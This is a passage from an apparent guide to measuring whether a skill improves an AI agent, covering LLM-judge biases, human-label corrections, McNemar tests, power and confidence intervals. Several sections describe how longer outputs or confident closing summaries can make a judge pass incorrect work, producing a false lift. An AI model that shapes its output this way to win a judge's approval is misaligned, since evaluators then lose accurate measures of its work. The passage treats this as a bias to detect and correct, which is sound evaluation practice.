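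*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested rewriting an unclear rubric, without using human labels, to make different judges agree. On a set of summaries, the rewritten rubric made the judges agree more with one another, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change (a difference of −0.007 in rank correlation, with a confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical answers, even agreement between the judges did not detectably improve. Presenting the original rubric as a list of smaller criteria slightly reduced agreement between judges on both sets. A clearer rubric probably leads judges to settle doubtful cases the same way, but not necessarily the way people would.

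Feuer and colleagues propose measuring how much a judge's scores move when only the formatting or emphasis of the rubric changes, then pulling all the scores closer together and adding random noise in proportion to that movement. Small differences that might come from wording then no longer look meaningful. The adjusted rankings had a correlation of 61 to 99% with the originals. The method shows the uncertainty but cannot determine which wording was right.

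The finance team would do better to test two wordings of the judge's instructions on a few workbooks that people have scored, then use the better one unchanged for the final runs. If the lift is positive with one reasonable wording and negative with the other, the team should report both results.

### Which errors cancel in a comparison

On a scale such as 1 to 5, an output's measured score is its true quality plus the judge's error. Subtracting the averages gives

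measured lift = true lift + (average error with the tool − average error without it)

A judge that scores every workbook half a point too high does not affect the lift, because the half point appears in both averages. (It does if many workbooks reach 5, since a better workbook then has no room to score higher.) Random variation between repeated scores also averages out over many tasks. An error that depends on something the tool changes remains in the result:

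| Error | When it cancels | When it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for length or formatting | Outputs have similar length and format in both conditions | The skill makes the agent write more or use more headings |
| Preference for the judge's own family | The same agent wrote both outputs in the same style | Another model wrote the skill, and its phrasing appears in the output |
| Leniency toward confident claims | It affects average scores equally in both conditions | The skill changes how the agent reports its work |
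| Sensitivity to rubric wording | The wording favors neither condition | The rubric repeats terms or conventions from the skill |

If a judge adds 0.1 points for every 100 words, a skill that lengthens the average report from 300 to 700 words without improving it raises the average score by 0.4 points on the 1 to 5 scale.

When a judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts, leniency distorts the lift in the same way as errors in a faulty assertion. It shrinks the lift if it is equal in both conditions, and can create a false lift if it is not. Suppose half the runs are correct with or without the skill, and the judge passes every correct run. Without the skill, it also passes 20% of the incorrect runs. The skill tells the agent to finish with a summary of its checks, and with this summary the judge passes 50% of the incorrect runs. The measured pass rate rises from 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% to 0.5 + 0.5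 × 0.5 = 75%, a lift of 15 points, even though the skill doesn't make any more runs correct.

The team can look for such errors without running the agent again. Yang and colleagues tested their judges by adding a harmless passage to an answer, and measured a length bias of 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. The finance team could similarly pad its baseline outputs to the length of the outputs made with the skill, or add a confident closing summary to runs that failed. If either edit alone raises the baseline score by 0.3 points and the measured lift is 0.4, most of the lift may come from presentation. A judge may recognize filler and mark it down, so a small change in the score does not rule out a length bias.

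People have to label outputs from both conditions to measure the judge's errors directly. Labels from the baseline alone would show how often the judge accepts bad baseline work, but not whether the skill has made bad work more convincing.

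## Correcting judge scores with a small set of human labels

A team can estimate an LLM judge's errors by having people grade a random sample of the outputs the judge graded, and then remove the average effect of those errors from the lift. The judge itself remains biased, and the team doesn't need to know what causes the bias.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Two numbers describe the errors of a judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct work that the judge passes. Specificity, q₀, is the share of incorrect work that it fails. For the judge of the finance team's notes, q₁ = 28/30 = 0.93 and q₀ = 4/10 = 0.40.

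Let θ be the true pass rate. In these symbols, the formula given earlier for faulty assertions makes the observed pass rate

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives p = θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1) + (1 − q₀), and therefore

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. In the paper's main example, q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, so p = 0.6θ + 0.3. A true rise of 20 points, from 50% to 70%, then appears as a rise of 12 points, from 60% to 72%. The correction recovers the true rates: (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 0.50 and (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 0.70.

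The team needs separate judge error rates for each condition to correct the false lift that occurs when a tool makes bad work more convincing. Suppose half the runs are correct in both conditions, but specificity falls to 0.5 with the tool. The judge then passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of the runs with the tool, compared with 60% without it, which is a false lift of 10 points.

| | True pass rate (%) | Judge's pass rate (%) | Corrected with the baseline's error rates (%) | Corrected with each condition's own error rates (%) |
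|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 50 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| With the tool | 50 | 70 | 67 | 50 |
| Lift (points) | 0 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

A team that labeled only baseline runs would increase the false lift, because the formula divides any remaining error by q₀ + q₁ − 1. This divisor, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For the judge of the notes it is 0.33, so the correction would triple that error.

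The team also has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from its labels, which takes more labels than one might expect. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce a confidence interval less than 10 points wide. In that example the judge passes 30% of the outputs, which at these error rates means that almost none are correct, and the interval is narrow partly because it cannot extend below zero. When half the outputs are correct, their formula gives an interval about 18 points wide from 200 labels, even with unlimited judged outputs. A plain average of 200 human labels would have an interval about 14 points wide, so the team would get a more precise estimate without the judge.

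Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal and half the outputs are correct, both must be above about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

### Prediction-powered inference

A second method needs no model of the judge's errors and also works for ratings. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for sciences such as astronomy and ecology, where a machine-learning system makes many predictions and researchers can check only a few. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the method to search results. This paper corrects the scores of a biased judge, whereas most research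 on LLM judges tries to build better judges.

Suppose the finance team has expanded its collection to 200 tasks and wants to know whether the skill makes workbooks clearer. The procedure has four steps:

1. The judge scores all 400 workbooks from 1 to 5.
2. A program picks 30 of the 200 tasks at random. People score both workbooks for each of these tasks, without seeing the judge's scores or knowing which workbook was made with the skill.
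3. The team compares the two lifts on the 30 tasks. If the judge's scores give 0.45 and the people's give 0.15, the judge overstates the lift by 0.30.
4. The team subtracts this error from the judge's lift on the other 170 tasks. If that lift is 0.40, the corrected lift is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10.

The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because a random sample of tasks has the same expected error as the rest. But it can be less precise than the human labels alone. With an erratic judge, the error measured on 30 tasks is itself mostly noise, and subtracting it adds that noise to the result. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic solve this problem in *PPI++* (2023) by giving the judge a weight λ:

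corrected lift = people's lift on the labeled tasks + λ × (judge's lift on the other tasks − judge's lift on the labeled tasks)

With λ = 1 this is the calculation above: 0.15 + (0.40 − 0.45) = 0.10. With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and the estimate is the people's 0.15. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the people's. For n labeled tasks out of N, it is

λ = Cov(people's difference, judge's difference) / [(1 + n / (N − n)) × Var(judge's difference)]

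where each "difference" is the score with the tool minus the score without it on one task.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) works out this paired version. People have to label the same tasks in both conditions so that the difference between their scores can be compared with the difference between the judge's. Pairing isn't always more precise in theory, but it generally was on the six sets of machine translations Gao and colleagues tested.

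The human labels also show how much labeling a judge saves. When there are many more judged tasks than labeled ones, the share of human labels saved is about equal to the squared correlation between the judge's score differences and people's score differences. The correlation between the scores themselves can be much higher. For example, a judge might agree with people that budget workbooks are usually clearer than tax workbooks but be unable to tell which of two budget workbooks is clearer. Its scores would correlate highly with people's, but it would save almost no labels in a paired comparison.

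### Comparing the two methods

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity formula for any informative but imperfect judge, and that the weighted version is more precise still. In simulations with a weak judge (sensitivity and specificity both 0.6), the formula's confidence intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of the weighted method.

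They then used votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged between 414 and 494 comparisons per pair of models, and they treated 10% of the human votes as the labeled sample. Over 1,000 random samples, the average width of the 90% confidence intervals was 0.27 to 0.30 for the weighted method, 0.35 to 0.44 for the unweighted one and 0.76 to 0.96 for the formula. The formula's intervals were useless because they covered most of the range from 0 to 1. The uncorrected judge's interval never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair.

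However, the judges don't seem to have reduced the number of human labels needed. A sample of 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the weighted method's. The values of J in this test were between 0.14 and 0.46, so the judges could add little information.

Lee and colleagues defend the formula on other grounds, namely that it doesn't need the labeled outputs to be a random sample of the ones under evaluation, as prediction-powered inference does. It requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so a team could reuse labels from an earlier project with a different pass rate. Suppose the sensitivity q₁ is 0.9, the specificity q₀ is 0.7, and only 25% of the old outputs were correct. The judge would have passed 45% of them, an error of 20 points. If the true pass rate is now 50%, the judge would pass 60%.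 Unweighted prediction-powered inference would subtract the old error and give 40%, while the formula would give the correct 50%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly such reuse can fail in a comparison. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered mathematics and biology questions with known answers, and an LLM judge graded them. The table gives Gemma's estimated accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points with 95% intervals, with Mistral Large as the judge.

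| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected judge | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Formula, one set of error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Formula, separate error rates, twice as many labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

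In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using one set of error rates for both turned a small advantage for Gemma into an apparent deficit of 33 points. The weighted method correctly showed Gemma ahead but overstated the difference, and its interval did not contain the true value. A second judge gave similar results, but it used the same labeled questions, so an unusual set could have affected both.

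Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each side and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. In biology this interval was far from zero, a clear sign that the two sides should not share error rates. In mathematics it included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a false difference. An interval that includes zero is therefore not enough to justify sharing error rates.

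The same agent with and without a skill will usually produce more similar work than two different models, so the judge's error rates should differ less. But a skill can change the length, format and confidence of the outputs, all of which affect judges. For a paired evaluation, the weighted method is better if people can label outputs from both conditions. The formula is useful mainly when the team has to rely on older labels and has reason to believe the judge's error rates haven't changed.

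### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

With few human labels, estimates of a judge's error rates can be far from the truth. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits this problem by restricting the rates to plausible ranges. The method first uses the human labels to calculate a 75% credible interval for how often the judge flags real failures and another for how often it flags good work. Each interval contains the true rate with 75% probability, given the data. The method then searches for the failure rate and the two judge rates that best explain all the human and judge labels together, keeping each judge rate within its interval.

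The restriction introduces a small bias but makes the estimate less variable. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe model responses, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Estimating the rates separately for outputs on which the judge was more or less confident raised the largest reduction to about 30%. The root mean squared error, which is in the same units as the estimate, fell by at most about 5% and 16%, respectively.

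The gains were largest with few labels. If the bounds are wrong and stay fixed, more data won't remove the bias, so methods without bounds eventually do better. The method estimates one failure rate at a time. When comparing two conditions, the biases in their estimates would not necessarily cancel, and Shen and colleagues did not test whether they do.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers often check a judge against a few dozen human labels, report high agreement, and then run statistical tests on the judge's scores as if people had given them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to measure how often this produces a false positive, a reported difference where none exists. A sound test at the usual threshold has a false-positive rate of 5%.

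For rating scales such as 1 to 5, the simulated false-positive rate was highest when agreement between the judge and people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range often called "almost perfect". The rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a Cohen's κ of 0.81 could still mean a false-positive rate of about 37%.

This happens because the simulated judges had a built-in preference for one condition. A lot of random noise in a judge's scores lowers agreement and hides the preference. When there is little noise, agreement is high and a small preference becomes statistically significant. In simulations without a built-in preference, the rate stayed at 5% at every level of agreement. High agreement is therefore not harmful in itself, but it does not rule out a bias toward one condition, which is the kind that matters in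 a comparison.

Arawjo also found such a false positive in real data, 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters had scored the topics about equally (p = 0.47). The average score of six LLM judges agreed well with the raters (weighted κ = 0.66 on a labeled sample), but it differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). After a correction based on 30 labeled essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the corrected analysis with 300 random samples of labels, 3.7% of the runs produced a false positive.

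### How many labels a judge replaces

Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies the weighted correction to common statistical tests. The paper recommends labeling at least 30 items in each condition, and the software reports no corrected results with fewer than 15. Eyre and Madras found in *Regression for the Mean* (2024) that prediction-powered inference can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels. This is partly because the team has to estimate the weight λ from those same labels. To steady the estimate, evalstats repeatedly draws random samples from the labeled items to measure how consistently the judge is informative, moves the weight toward that result, and widens the confidence interval to allow for the remaining uncertainty.

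The benefit of the judge can be expressed as an effective sample size, the number of human-labeled tasks that would give the same precision without a judge. For n labeled tasks out of N, and a squared correlation ρ² between judge and people,

effective sample size = n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

With 30 labeled tasks among 200 and ρ² = 0.4, this is

30 / [1 − 0.4 × (1 − 30/200)] = 30 / 0.66 ≈ 45

So the judge's 400 scores help about as much as having people label 15 more tasks. The effective sample size would be 36 with ρ² = 0.2 and 61 with ρ² = 0.6. Running and judging more tasks adds little, because at ρ² = 0.4 the effective sample size with 30 labels can't exceed 30 / 0.6 = 50.

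Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between judge and human scores, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.6, and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. The judge that scored the finance team's notes agreed with a person on 80% of them, but the squared correlation between their verdicts was 0.16. In a paired evaluation, the team should calculate the correlation from the differences between conditions.

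*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller still. A judge with a reference answer or access to the files may be more accurate than the agent, in which case the limit of half doesn't apply.

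The finance team doesn't need the correction for its original 20 tasks, because people can score all 40 workbooks. evalstats also requires at least 50 judged items to apply it. The correction becomes useful with a few hundred tasks, when labeling every workbook would be too expensive.

### An example in which correction reveals a gain

Arawjo illustrates the method with a fictional student who has built an AI tool for practicing job interviews. The tool's written feedback is too wordy, so the student adds about two dozen style rules to its instructions. The student then generates feedback on 60 practice sessions with and without the rules, and an LLM judge scores each piece out of 25.

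The judge's scores show no clear effect from the rules, with a lift of −0.08 points and a 95% confidence interval from −1.15 to 0.98. But the judge favors long answers, and the rules make the feedback shorter. The student scores a random sample of 15 sessions in both conditions, without knowing which version is which. Agreement with the judge is high (0.83), so an ordinary agreement check would not have revealed the bias. Correcting the judge's scores with the student's gives a lift of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

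The example uses real style rules but synthetic scores, so it doesn't show how often real judges hide improvements. Arawjo set the true gain at 1.5 points and gave the judge a preference for length that almost canceled it. Over 60 simulated repetitions, the average estimated gain was 0.24 points before correction and 1.46 after, but the conclusion changed from "no effect" to "gain" in only about 63% of repetitions. The example shows that the correction can work even when nobody suspects a length bias, and that 15 labels per condition are often too few to detect a real gain.

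### What correction cannot repair

The correction assumes that the human labels are correct. If the people who label the workbooks also prefer longer ones, the corrected lift will reflect that preference. Random labeling mistakes do less damage, but they lower the correlation with the judge and widen the interval. Arawjo advises using a judge only for qualities on which people agree substantially. If two accountants can't agree on which workbooks are clear, the finance team needs to define clarity better before using a judge to score it.

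The labeled tasks also have to be a random sample. If people label only the outputs that look suspicious, or the short ones, the judge's average error on those may be quite different from its error on the rest. In Arawjo's simulations of non-random labeling, the corrected paired t-test, a standard test for paired scores, still had an average false-positive rate of 5.4%, but the rate reached 22% in the worst case. A program should therefore pick the tasks at random, and people should label both outputs for every task it picks.

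A team should not tune the judge on the same labels it uses for the correction. If it rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with them, the judge will look more accurate on those tasks than it is on the others, and the correction will be too small. Even informal changes have this effect. The team should therefore set aside some labeled tasks for improving the judge and use different ones for the correction.

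When a team has few labels, setting some aside to train the judge leaves fewer for correcting its scores. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Zrnic and Candès describe a valid way to use one small set of labels both to train a predictor and to correct it, and found it more precise than splitting the set once. The method suits a judge that a program trains automatically. A person who tunes a judge's prompt by hand can't forget the labels they have read, so the team still needs separate sets for tuning and correction.

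Perfect agreement on a small sample is also a problem. If a judge matches people on all 30 labeled tasks, the method estimates the judge's error as exactly zero, although the judge may well make mistakes on the other 170. Until evalstats handles this case, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labeled set for each condition, one where the judge's score is one step too high and one where it is one step too low. This leaves the estimated bias at zero but keeps the interval from being too narrow. A team that does this should say so in its report.

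## What can be concluded from a few dozen tasks

The finance team's agent passed 10 of its 20 tasks without the skill and 15 with it. These totals leave open how many tasks changed from fail to pass and how many changed the other way, and the strength of the evidence depends on both. Suppose the 20 pairs of runs came out like this:

| | Passes with the skill | Fails with the skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
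| Passes without the skill | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Fails without the skill | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The lift is (6 − 1)/20 = 25 percentage points. It might have been different if the team had picked 20 other tasks from its past work, or if the agent had attempted the same tasks again. The team therefore needs to know how likely chance alone is to produce a lift this large.

### McNemar's test

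Thirteen tasks had the same result in both conditions, so they don't favor either one. The other seven are discordant pairs, tasks that the agent passed in one condition and failed in the other. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the discordant pairs.

If the skill has no effect, a task has the same chance of passing with it as without it. A discordant pair is then equally likely to be a gain or a regression, so the exact form of McNemar's test is the sign test from the blind comparison, with gains and regressions in place of wins and losses. Seven pairs have 2⁷ = 128 equally likely outcomes. One outcome consists of seven gains, and seven outcomes contain six gains and one regression, which gives

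p = 2 × (7 + 1)/128 = 0.125

If the skill were useless, one in eight evaluations with seven discordant pairs would still produce a split at least this uneven. That probability, 0.125, is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the team hasn't shown that the skill helps. The skill may still help, because 20 tasks are often too few to reveal a real improvement.

The exact test is stricter than its threshold suggests, because seven pairs allow only a few values of p. A 7–0 split gives 0.016 and a 6–1 split gives 0.125, with nothing in between. The mid-p version is less strict because it counts only half the probability of the split that actually occurred:

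mid-p = 2 × (1/128 + ½ × 7/128) = 9/128 = 0.07

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, concluded that the mid-p version of the test is a better choice than the exact version. Arawjo tested both versions in simulated comparisons where neither condition was better. With 20 tasks, the exact test gave a false positive 0.3% of the time and mid-p 0.9%, averaged over many kinds of data. Both rates are far below the 5% the threshold allows. The team should choose a version before it sees the results, although here neither version gives a p-value below 0.05.

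Some software reports an approximation of McNemar's test that needs about 25 discordant pairs, so it is unreliable in small evaluations. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the exact test for this reason.

The next table shows the fewest gains needed to bring p below 0.05 for a given number of regressions. The lifts assume 20 tasks.

| Regressions | Gains needed, exact test | Lift (points) | Gains needed, mid-p | Lift (points) |
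|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 | 8 | 35 | 7 | 30 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 9 | 35 |
| 3 | 12 | 45 | 11 | 40 |

With no regressions, a lift of 25 points would have been significant by mid-p. With one, the team needed a seventh gain.

Tasks with the same result in both conditions don't change p, just as ties don't in the blind comparison, so the team should report the lift and all four counts with p. Six gains and one regression among 200 tasks would be a lift of only 2.5 points.

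### How many tasks a given lift requires

Score each task +1 for a gain, −1 for a regression and 0 otherwise. The lift is the average of these scores. With b gains and c regressions among N tasks, their variance is

σ² = (b + c)/N − [(b − c)/N]²

For the finance team, the variance is 0.35 − 0.0625 = 0.2875, so the standard deviation σ is 0.536. The standard error, which is the measured lift's typical distance from the true lift, is σ/√N = 0.536/√20 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

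Statistical power is the probability that an evaluation detects a true difference of a stated size. A measured lift is significant at the 0.05 level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen in 80% of evaluations, the true lift δ must be another 0.84 standard errors further out. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for N gives

N = ((1.96 + 0.84)σ/δ)²

For a true lift of 25 points, N = (2.8 × 0.536/0.25)² ≈ 36.1, so the team needs about 37 tasks. The same equation gives the smallest lift that an evaluation of fixed size can reliably detect:

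δ = 2.8σ/√N = 2.8 × 0.536/√20 ≈ 0.34

With twenty tasks, the team can therefore detect a lift of about 34 points. Detecting smaller lifts requires far more tasks, because halving δ roughly quadruples N. If 35% of the pairs are again discordant but the lift is only 10 points, then σ² = 0.35 − 0.01 = 0.34, and the team needs 267 tasks.

| True lift (points) | Tasks needed, 20% discordant | Tasks needed, 35% discordant | Tasks needed, 50% discordant |
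|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 149 | 267 | 385 |
| 15 | 62 | 115 | 167 |
| 20 | 32 | 61 | 91 |
| 25 | Impossible | 37 | 55 |
| 30 | Impossible | 23 | 36 |

The lift cannot exceed the share of discordant pairs, so two entries are impossible. In the office tasks that Tank and Nama studied, 877 of 4,374 comparisons (20%) were discordant. A team can estimate this share from a pilot or earlier evaluations.

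These figures come from an approximation that is slightly optimistic for small samples. If gains occur on 30% of tasks and regressions on 5%, 37 tasks give a power of about 78% with the mid-p test and 70% with the exact test. With 20 tasks, power falls to 45% with mid-p and 32% with the exact test, so an evaluation like the finance team's will miss a true lift of 25 points more often than not.

Planning the next evaluation around the observed lift is risky, because 25 points may be a lucky result. If the true lift is 15 points, the team needs 115 tasks, not 37. A better choice for δ is the smallest lift that would justify installing the skill.

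If the first result misses the threshold and the team then adds 17 tasks to the original 20 and tests all 37 together, a useless skill gets a second chance to pass by chance alone. Two equally spaced tests raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8%, and every further test raises it more. Running 37 new tasks and analyzing them on their own avoids the problem. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a test that remains valid however often the evaluator looks at the results. In simulations, it needed 1.8 to 2.3 times as many questions as a single planned test.

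### Why pairing saves tasks

If the team had used different tasks in the two conditions, the variance of the difference would have been the sum of the two separate variances:

0.75 × 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.4375

By the same formula, detecting a 25-point lift would then take 55 tasks in each condition, or 110 runs. The paired design takes 74 runs on 37 tasks. Its variance is lower because the same tasks tend to be hard with and without the skill, and subtracting one result from the other removes much of that shared difficulty. In symbols,

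σ² = variance with the skill + variance without it − 2 × covariance

where the covariance is positive if the two conditions tend to pass and fail on the same tasks.

Kotawala measured the saving from pairing on published results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. In 40 comparisons between small open models, an unpaired analysis needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one (range 1.33 to 5.39). These models answered single questions. The saving may be smaller for agents, because random variation between runs weakens the correlation between the conditions. In the finance team's example, the saving is a factor of 1.5.

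The paper wrongly attributes the unpaired formula to Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller recommends analyzing question-by-question differences "wherever practicable" and states that the sample-size formula assumes this paired analysis. That formula subtracts the covariance, and with one run per condition it is the same as the one above. The 2.15-fold saving is real, but it is relative to unpaired analysis, not to Miller's method.

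Kotawala also warns of a mistake that could halve the planned sample. In the example, two models have pass rates of 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.30 between their results on the same question, and the correct sample is 1,028 questions. According to the paper, a standard textbook formula and two popular calculators, G\*Power and R's pwr package, give 736 per group. A user who multiplies 736 by 1 − 0.30 to allow for pairing gets only 515. The adjustment fails because 736 accounts for the variance of only one model's results, while the variance of the difference depends on both.

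The arithmetic is right, but the error may not come from the calculators. Two independent groups need about 1,470 questions each, so 736 is too low even before the adjustment. That figure is correct for comparing one group with a fixed, known pass rate, and probably neither calculator returns it when the user correctly selects a two-group comparison. A third package, statsmodels, returns 1,471, which the same adjustment turns into an accurate 1,030. Kotawala does not claim that the mistake has affected published evaluations. It would give the finance team 19 tasks instead of 37, so the existing 20 would seem sufficient. Calculating σ from the paired results avoids the mistake.

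### Confidence intervals for small samples

A 95% confidence interval shows which lifts are compatible with the data. If the evaluation were repeated many times, intervals computed this way should contain the true lift 95% of the time. The most common method is to take the measured lift plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the finance team this gives 25 ± 23.5, or 1.5 to 48.5 points. The interval excludes zero, so a team that looked only at the interval would declare the skill a success, even though the lift is not statistically significant under McNemar's test on the same data.

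The interval is too narrow because it relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies treating a sample's average as normally distributed only when the sample is large. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows what goes wrong in small samples. If an agent passes all 20 tasks, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, as if the agent could never fail a task. If it passes nearly all of them, the interval can extend above 100%. In simulations with pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, 95% intervals for a single pass rate contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 tasks, and less often with fewer. Intervals for paired comparisons had the same problem.

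Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, which starts from assumptions about what is plausible and updates them with the data. For a paired comparison, a program draws 10,000 combinations of two pass rates and a correlation, assuming that all pass rates are equally likely and that positive correlations are more likely than negative ones. It then weights each combination by how well it explains the observed results. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted differences between the two pass rates. In the simulations, these intervals were accurate even for very small samples, unlike those from the normal approximation and the bootstrap.

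The bootstrap draws N tasks at random from the N tasks tested, allowing repeats, and calculates the lift. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the lifts forms the interval. The method can only reuse results that occurred, so if 20 tasks produce five gains and no regressions, no resample will contain a regression, although the next 20 tasks easily might.

Arawjo compared these methods with Bonett and Price's 2004 interval. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals for a paired pass-or-fail lift contained the true value. The artificial data include some extremely lopsided cases, and the benchmark data are random samples from real model results.

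| Method | Artificial data, 15 tasks (%) | Artificial data, 100 tasks (%) | Benchmark data, 15 tasks (%) | Benchmark data, 100 tasks (%) | Power, artificial data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett–Price | 99.2 | 96.7 | 98.2 | 96.8 | 20.4 |
| Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues | 98.6 | 95.7 | 97.1 | 96.2 | 24.4 |
| Bootstrap | 62.9 | 88.6 | 83.0 | 95.5 | 25.6 |

Arawjo recommends Bonett–Price intervals and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. The case against bootstrap intervals is convincing for a few dozen tasks, but their poor result at 100 comes from the artificial data. On benchmark data, their coverage was close to 95% by 80 tasks. Kotawala likewise found a bootstrap test accurate with 500 tasks.

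The choice between the other two is much closer. Bonett–Price was slightly safer in the worst scenario, where its intervals contained the true lift 91.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian method. But the Bayesian method detected real differences more often. Bonett–Price is easier to calculate by hand, and the formula appears in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*. In effect, it adds one imaginary gain and one imaginary regression to the data:

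(b − c)/(N + 2) ± 1.96 × √[b + c + 2 − (b − c)²/(N + 2)] / (N + 2)

For six gains and one regression among 20 tasks, this is

5/22 ± 1.96 × √(9 − 25/22)/22 = 0.227 ± 0.250

The interval runs from −2 to +48 points and includes zero, which agrees with McNemar's test. The team can report a measured improvement of 25 points but cannot rule out anything from slight harm to a gain of almost 50 points. If an LLM judge decided which tasks passed, the interval does not account for the judge's errors, which need a separate correction.

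Small samples are less of a problem for ratings and fractional scores than for pass-or-fail results. In Arawjo's simulations, the ordinary t-interval for paired differences contained the true value about 94 to 95% of the time even with 15 items, although it did much worse in a few extreme scenarios.

### Tasks that are not independent

All the calculations so far assume that each task provides separate evidence. Suppose the finance team's 20 requests came from only five workbooks, four from each. If the skill helps with one request because it explains an unusual layout, it will probably help with the other three from that workbook. The team then has fewer than 20 independent results.

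The design effect measures the loss. For clusters of m related tasks,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where the intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how similar the lifts are within a cluster. It is 0 if tasks from the same workbook are no more alike than others, and 1 if they all show the same lift. With four requests per workbook and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. The 20 tasks are worth about 10.5 independent ones, and the 37 needed for 80% power become about 70.

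Miller calculated how much clustering changes the standard errors of real models' scores:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Standard error if clustering is ignored (points) | Standard error with clustering (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 text passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 text passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |

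Those are errors in a single model's score. In a paired comparison, related tasks increase the error only if their score differences are correlated, but even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark into 14 subjects. For one pair of models the ICC was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject the design effect was 31.5. Accounting for this clustering raised the number of questions needed to confirm that pair's ranking from 433 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

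Subjects should count as clusters if the aim is to predict performance on subjects outside the benchmark, but not if those 14 are the only ones of interest. The finance team wants to know about future workbooks, so its workbooks are clusters.

A simple remedy is to average the lift within each workbook and treat each average as one result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does something similar for questions with several paraphrases, resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. With only five workbooks, though, no method can recover much information. Bowyer and colleagues found that normal-approximation intervals were too narrow in small samples, even with a correction for clustering. A Bayesian model that let difficulty vary between clusters was accurate, but they tested it on single pass rates, not paired lifts. The better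 solution is to collect one request from each of 20 workbooks.

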